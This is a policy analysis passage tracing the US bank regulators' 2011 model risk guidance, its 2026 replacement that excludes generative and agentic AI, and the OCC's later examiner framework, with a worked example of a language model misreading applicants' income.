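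State of AI, an unsigned wiki, quotes the letter as recommending "outcome analysis rather than an over-reliance on controls" for generative AI. If the quotation is accurate, the institute was asking supervisors to rely on one of the three parts of validation in the 2011 guidance, not to discard the guidance. The advice is doubtful where errors are rare and expensive. A bank that has checked 300 summaries knows so little about its error rate that it must rely heavily on controls such as human review.

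The American Bankers Association answered the same White House request. ABA Banking Journal (2025), the association's own publication, reports that the association cited the model risk guidance as proof that regulators already supervised banks' use of AI. The association also asked regulators to update the guidance, after public comment, because the text predated technological advances. These positions are consistent if the guidance covers AI but describes tests that suit older models. At least one reply to the Treasury's 2024 request for comment had also asked for an update after public comment.

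The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) made a smaller request, asking the government to clarify how existing guidance on model risk and outside suppliers applied to banks, nonbanks and their service providers. Including service providers might have eased the vendor problem, since the agencies had addressed their 2011 guidance only to banks.

The Alliance for Innovative Regulation and Google Cloud argued in a joint paper that banks should keep using established model risk frameworks for generative AI. Google sells generative AI to banks, and it is easier to sell to a bank that already has an approval process.

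The advocacy groups' 2021 request that model risk include discriminatory outcomes now also applies to language models. A customer service system could have a low overall error rate and still give worse answers to people who write in imperfect English.

The first official concession came in October 2025, when the OCC wrote in Bulletin 2025-26 that its guidance did not "require community banks to perform annual model validation". The 2011 text had called only for a yearly review, so the OCC was correcting a stricter reading of it. The correction lends some support to the bankers' complaint that examiners had come to demand more than the guidance required.

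### The House letter and the 2019 legal opinion

In a letter on November 21, 2025, House Financial Services Committee chairman French Hill and 14 other Republicans asked the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision and the heads of the OCC and the FDIC to rescind the model risk guidance immediately. They made the same request about guidance on leveraged lending, venture loans and outside suppliers, and did not mention AI.

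The lawmakers wrote that examiners had stretched the guidance to cover models of every kind and even "non-models". They said examiners had read the "rigorous control process" in the 2011 footnote to mean compliance with the guidance itself. If examiners did this, they misread the footnote, which placed qualitative approaches outside the guidance. The lawmakers' claim that the guidance had originally focused on models central to a bank's financial condition is less well supported, because the 2011 list of uses began with such models but ended with "many other activities".

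They also complained that banks had built multi-stage bureaucracies to validate tools with no financial consequence and had passed the cost on to customers. They gave no figures. The argument is plausible for a bank with thousands of minor tools, but it is a stronger case for exempting those tools than for withdrawing the guidance for credit models.

Their legal argument relied on an opinion from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires agencies to submit each new rule to Congress before it takes effect. The Federal Reserve had never submitted SR 11-7. When Senator Thom Tillis asked whether it should have, the Federal Reserve replied that such letters are not binding. In *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019), GAO accepted that SR 11-7 was non-binding but concluded that it was still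 a rule under the Act.

GAO relied on the statute's broad definition of a rule, which includes agency statements of general applicability and future effect that interpret or prescribe policy. SR 11-7 applied to all banks supervised by the Federal Reserve and set expectations for their future conduct. The statute exempts procedural rules that do not substantially affect outsiders, but GAO held that SR 11-7 did not qualify because it could lead banks to change their internal operations.

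The opinion did not void the guidance. *The Congressional Review Act* (Brannon and Carey, 2024) explains that Congress has treated the publication of such an opinion in the Congressional Record as if the agency had submitted the rule. Members can then vote to overturn the rule, as Congress did with another agency's action in 2018. Congress never overturned SR 11-7. The opinion considered only the Federal Reserve's letter, though GAO's reasoning seems to fit the OCC's identical text.

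The procedural fault was unrelated to whether the guidance suited language models. The Federal Reserve could have addressed it by submitting the 2011 text to Congress unchanged.

A discussion draft of a bill from the House Financial Services Committee (2026), dated January 8, would have given regulators a year from enactment to clarify the guidance for models "making substantial use of artificial intelligence", with a period for public comment. The draft did not propose repealing the guidance.

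### The model risk chiefs' dissent

*BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say 'no'* reported that senior model risk executives at US banks disagreed with the Bank Policy Institute about repeal. They wanted consistent supervision and audit of models. Central Banking's version of the article noted that the institute had not necessarily persuaded risk managers at its own member banks.

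These executives had an interest in the outcome, since the guidance helped justify their departments. Their objection still deserves weight, because they did the work the institute described as burdensome. Effective challenge depends partly on a reviewer's influence, and some of that influence came from the guidance, because a validator who wanted to delay a profitable model could cite it knowing that the bank's examiners also used it.

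Shared guidance matters more when the technical questions are unsettled. For a language model, each bank has to decide what counts as a material error, how many summaries to read and how large a vendor update must be to require a new test. The 2011 guidance did not answer those questions, but it called for an independent reviewer to raise them and gave auditors and examiners at different banks a common starting point.

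## The 2026 replacement and the exclusion of generative AI

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC withdrew the 2011 guidance, as House Republicans had asked, and replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is 12 pages long, down from 21. The agencies kept most of the 2011 vocabulary, including validation, conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and effective challenge, but asked less of banks at nearly every point.

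| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that uses theory to turn data into estimates | Only a "complex" method of this kind |
| Which banks | Banks under the Federal Reserve and OCC; from 2017, FDIC banks with at least $1 billion in assets | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
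| Model inventory | Banks should keep one | "Common industry practice" |
| Evidence of conceptual soundness | An understanding of the design and its theory | Theory for some models, interpretability measures or benchmarking for others |
| Departing from the guidance | No statement in the text | "Will not result in supervisory criticism" |

The agencies did not define "complex". They excluded simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A program that blocks every payment to a name on a sanctions list is therefore outside the guidance, which partly addresses banks' old complaint about compliance tools. A credit scorecard with three inputs is harder to classify, because anyone can run its formula in a spreadsheet. It probably stays in scope, since a statistical method produced its coefficients and the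 agencies applied their principles to "traditional statistical and quantitative models".

The agencies also narrowed the definition of model risk to the potential for "adverse financial consequences". In 2021 a coalition of advocacy groups had asked them to widen it to include discriminatory outcomes. On the natural reading, harm to an applicant rejected by a biased lending model counts only if it costs the bank money, for example through fines or lawsuits.

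The $30 billion threshold leaves out the great majority of US banks by number, but the agencies said the guidance could be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models or with business outside traditional community banking.

Large banks also gained more discretion, because they can now rank their models by materiality, which depends on how much business rests on a model's output and what the output is for. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may do little more than list it, monitor it and watch for signs that it has become material. This addresses the lawmakers' complaint about bureaucracies that validated trivial tools. The weakness is that the bank judges its own models, and if it underrates a model's materiality, it will also check that model less.

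### Evidence in place of theory

In 2021 the agencies asked whether evidence about a model's outputs could substitute for an understanding of its design. They came close to answering in 2026, when they wrote that theory may matter for some models but that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. A bank with a boosted-tree credit model can now cite that sentence when it submits explanation charts instead of an account of how the model works.

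The agencies did not say which models qualify or how reliable an interpretability measure has to be, so two examiners can still disagree about the same charts. Benchmarking can also falsely reassure a validator. If a bank's old loan records make missed payments look harmless, as with the faulty scorecard described earlier, a boosted-tree model and an older scorecard trained on those records may both learn the same mistake and therefore agree. To catch the fault, the bank needs a benchmark built on different data, such as a credit bureau's score.

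The Federal Reserve and the other agencies acknowledged that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology behind a model it buys from a vendor. They said the same principles still apply, and that sound practice includes understanding the model's design and development data. A bank can have an outside party validate the model. But the agencies again addressed the guidance only to banks, so a small bank has no more power than before to make a vendor disclose information.

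### When an examiner can still object

The promise of no supervisory criticism has an exception in the guidance's first footnote, which still allows examiners to act on violations of law and on "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk".

Suppose a bank has used a scorecard for two years without an independent check. If the score is badly wrong and the loans are going bad, an examiner can call the practice unsafe and demand a correction. If nothing has gone wrong yet, the examiner has a weaker case than under SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve argued in 2021 that examiners need to catch problems early, and early problems rarely look unsafe. The OCC and FDIC's new standards for matters requiring attention also make it harder for examiners to act early.

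The disclaimer may also weaken validators inside the banks, who can now cite only principles that the regulators say they won't enforce.

### Footnote 3

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI models from the guidance in footnote 3, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving." They wrote that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, so a neural network that scores loan applicants remains subject to the same principles as a logistic regression.

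The exclusion settled the question of whether a language model's answer counts as a quantitative estimate. The agencies set the scope by technology rather than output, so a language model is now excluded whether it answers in prose or in numbers.

Excluding generative AI means the guidance offers the least help with the tools that validators find hardest. If a bank replaces a boosted-tree credit model with a language model, which is harder to validate, the lending decision moves outside the guidance. The bank would still owe rejected applicants specific reasons under consumer law, and examiners could still act on an unsafe practice.

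The agencies didn't define "generative" or "agentic" in the guidance. Many banks use language models to sort text, for example to flag complaints that mention fraud. Such a tool may count as generative if it writes the word "fraud" but not if it returns a score between 0 and 1.

The OCC rescinded its 2021 examiner handbook on the same day. Footnote 3 contains a less detailed version of the handbook's advice to match controls to the risk of the task.

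### An income reader and a credit score

Many lending systems combine tools that the 2026 guidance covers with tools it excludes. Suppose a language model extracts an applicant's monthly income from bank statements, and a machine learning model uses that figure, among others, to estimate the chance of default. The guidance applies to the machine learning model but not to the language model.

In this invented case, an applicant earns $4,000 a month, owes $1,800 a month in debt payments, and has moved $2,000 from savings into the account the bank sees. The language model counts the transfer as income.

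| | Correct reading | Misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 45% | 30% |
| Predicted chance of default | 18% | 11% |
| Decision with a 15% cutoff | Decline | Approve |

The credit model worked correctly, but the number it was given was false. If the same mistake affects 300 of the 30,000 loans the bank makes in a year, the bank will expect 33 of those 300 borrowers to default, when the true figure is about 54. Across all 30,000 loans, with an average predicted risk of 8%, the bank expects 2,400 defaults, and chance alone could move the count by about 90 in either direction. Back-testing the credit model, the check the bank is most likely to run, would therefore not reveal the 21 extra defaults as a problem.

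Comparing the reader's figures with the statements works much better. As with the contract summaries, a random sample of 300 would very probably reveal an error rate of 1%. The comparison is also easier than judging a summary, because there is usually one correct figure for an applicant's income.

The guidance supports this check indirectly. The agencies listed input quality among the sources of model risk and described testing that includes a critical assessment of data quality, so a validator reviewing the credit model could insist on sampling the income figures. But the guidance does not call for an inventory entry for the income reader, or for a new test when the vendor replaces the language model behind it. That replacement would change the source of one of the credit model's main inputs without changing the credit model's code or documentation.

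American Banker's opinion essay *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026) traces the effects further, to the reserves that banks set aside for expected loan losses. If each default in the example costs $10,000, the bank's reserves are $210,000 too low. Auditors check those reserves regardless of what the model risk guidance covers.

### Relief, and a gap

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, explained the exclusion ten days after the agencies announced it. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026), she said supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose, and that new technologies might need a different approach. She expected "other risk-management and governance practices" to support banks' use of generative and agentic AI. She asked the audience which parts of model risk management should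 apply to AI, and left the question open.

Bowman also described the new guidance as covering traditional models and "basic AI applications". That is narrower than footnote 3, which keeps all non-generative, non-agentic AI in scope, however complicated. Bowman was speaking personally, so the footnote is the better guide to the guidance's scope.

The American Bankers Association welcomed the change as making room for responsible innovation, according to another opinion essay, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* explains that banks had largely managed AI through two frameworks, one for model risk and one for outside suppliers, and that regulators had now taken generative and agentic AI out of the model risk framework. Bowman said the regulators were also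 working to simplify the supplier framework.

The essay that reported the association's welcome makes the main case against the exclusion. It argues that the OCC was right to remove a framework that did not fit language models, but created a risk by not replacing it. Examiners would still ask how a bank tests and challenges its AI, and the bank would have to devise its own answer. The essay is less reliable on the law. It treats the Government Accountability Office's 2019 opinion as finding that SR 11-7 carried full supervisory force, although GAO had accepted that the guidance was non-binding.

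The essay's point about agents is stronger. Under SR 11-7, a bank could name an owner and a validator for each model. When several agents work in sequence, each uses the previous one's output as input, so an early mistake can spread before anyone notices. The essay cites a finding by the company Galileo AI that one compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within four hours, but it gives no details of the experiment, so the figure is weak evidence of how a bank's own agents would behave. The income reader has the same problem on a small scale, with only two tools in the chain.

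*Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* defends the agencies but gives banks much the same warning. It calls full validation before deployment nearly impossible for tools that keep changing, and argues that delay can also do harm. A bank that waits to validate a defensive cybersecurity tool may be less safe than one that uses it, because attackers can strike in the meantime. That is a good reason to exempt urgent defensive tools, but not to exempt an income reader, since the bank could have kept reading statements by hand while it checked 300 of them.

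Some lawyers expected regulators to fill the gap soon. In May, Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) cited the OCC's spring risk report as a sign that more guidance was coming. The OCC had endorsed banks' "measured approach" to adopting generative and agentic AI in their operations and customer service.

### Examiners ask anyway

By June, examiners were asking banks about AI during routine examinations. The Daily Record (2026), citing three unnamed sources, reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve wanted banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening.

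*U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that examiners asked who could step in when a system failed, whether the bank could shut it down, and what backup it had. They also asked whether vendors and their subcontractors met the standards that regulators applied to the bank, and whether AI tools were using data without authorization. The agencies were gathering facts and had not demanded particular practices. But with no rulebook for AI, examiners were stretching existing tools to cover it, including model risk guidance. Bowman had cited this kind of stretching as a reason for the exclusion only weeks before.

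In July Bowman argued for restraint in supervising banks' use of AI. *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) introduced a draft report from the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators. Bowman said banks should be specific about how they use AI and whether the use is material, and that lower-risk uses should get lighter oversight. A week later Bowman said supervision should not hinder banks' adoption of AI, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's Bowman Says Tailored AI Supervision Drives Financial Inclusion*. Neither position includes a standard for how many bank statements a validator should check.

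State regulators were more concrete. In September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use when inspecting a bank's AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Most of those banks have well under $30 billion in assets, so the federal guidance had largely not applied to them, even for ordinary machine learning.

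Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that federal examiners had tools to make sure AI systems operate safely, even though recent guidance had stopped short of rules. The June examinations support Harker in part, since examiners had many questions to ask, but they lacked an agreed way to judge the answers.

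Others wanted more than existing tools. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had excluded agentic AI from their guidance that year. By late October, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, had asked regulators to scrap the policies that made it harder for examiners to criticize banks. She warned that the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Her objection also matters for the April guidance, because the exception for unsafe practices offers no protection if examiners can't readily use it.

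### The OCC's framework for its examiners

On November 4 the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued as Bulletin 2026-54, gave examiners a framework for judging the answers and reviewing banks' use of "super intelligence", or SI. The term comes from a recent executive order and covers the technologies that the OCC used to call artificial intelligence. It does not imply superhuman ability. The OCC said it had prepared the framework with the help of SI, and that a human had reviewed, edited and approved it.

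The OCC's framework for examining banks' use of super intelligence (SI) sets no expectations or enforceable standards for banks, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The OCC aimed it mainly at the generative and agentic systems that footnote 3 had left out. It told examiners to look at how SI changes the credit, compliance and operational risks a bank already manages, rather than treat SI as a separate category of risk.

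The OCC grouped 16 components under six pillars. The last column below applies each pillar to the income reader, as an illustration.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | The income reader |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | It reports income and cannot approve loans |
| Risk | What follows if its output is unfit for use | The bank makes loans it would have declined |
| Control | What prevents wrong or unauthorized actions | Staff review readings far above the income an applicant stated |
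| Oversight | Who monitors the system and answers for it | A named lending manager receives monthly error counts |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and keeps working | Staff can go back to reading statements by hand |
| Assurance | What shows that the controls still work | Staff check a new sample after each vendor update |

The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers. The OCC suggested classifying a system by the consequences of failure, the authority the bank gives it and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This avoids the oddity in footnote 3, which makes the guidance's scope depend on the kind of technology.

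According to Morrison Foerster's law firm alert *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the factors in this classification include whether a decision can be reversed and what other systems depend on the output. An income reader takes no action itself and would look harmless if an examiner considered it alone. An examiner would notice it because of the second factor, since its risk comes from the credit model that depends on it.

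The framework brings back model risk management in a weaker form. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, some model risk management principles "may be instructive" for developing, validating and monitoring SI. Banks may adapt the amount, frequency and independence of testing for systems that give varying answers or that a vendor keeps updating. The framework also covers monitoring for rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance. This suits language models well because an occasional fault barely changes an average.

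The law firm noted that banks can still see from the framework what examiners may consider. Banks will probably prepare for questions on those points despite the OCC's disclaimer about expectations. Bankers complained for years that examiners turned suggestions into requirements in this way. How much the disclaimer matters will depend on whether examiners accept a bank that manages its AI differently. The framework guides only OCC examiners, not those of the Federal Reserve or the FDIC.

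### The promised request for information

The American Bankers Association asked in 2025 for public comment before any update to the guidance. In April 2026 the OCC (2026) announced that the three agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. In early July Tolomia still described the request as a plan. By early December, more than seven months after the update, the agencies had apparently still not issued it.
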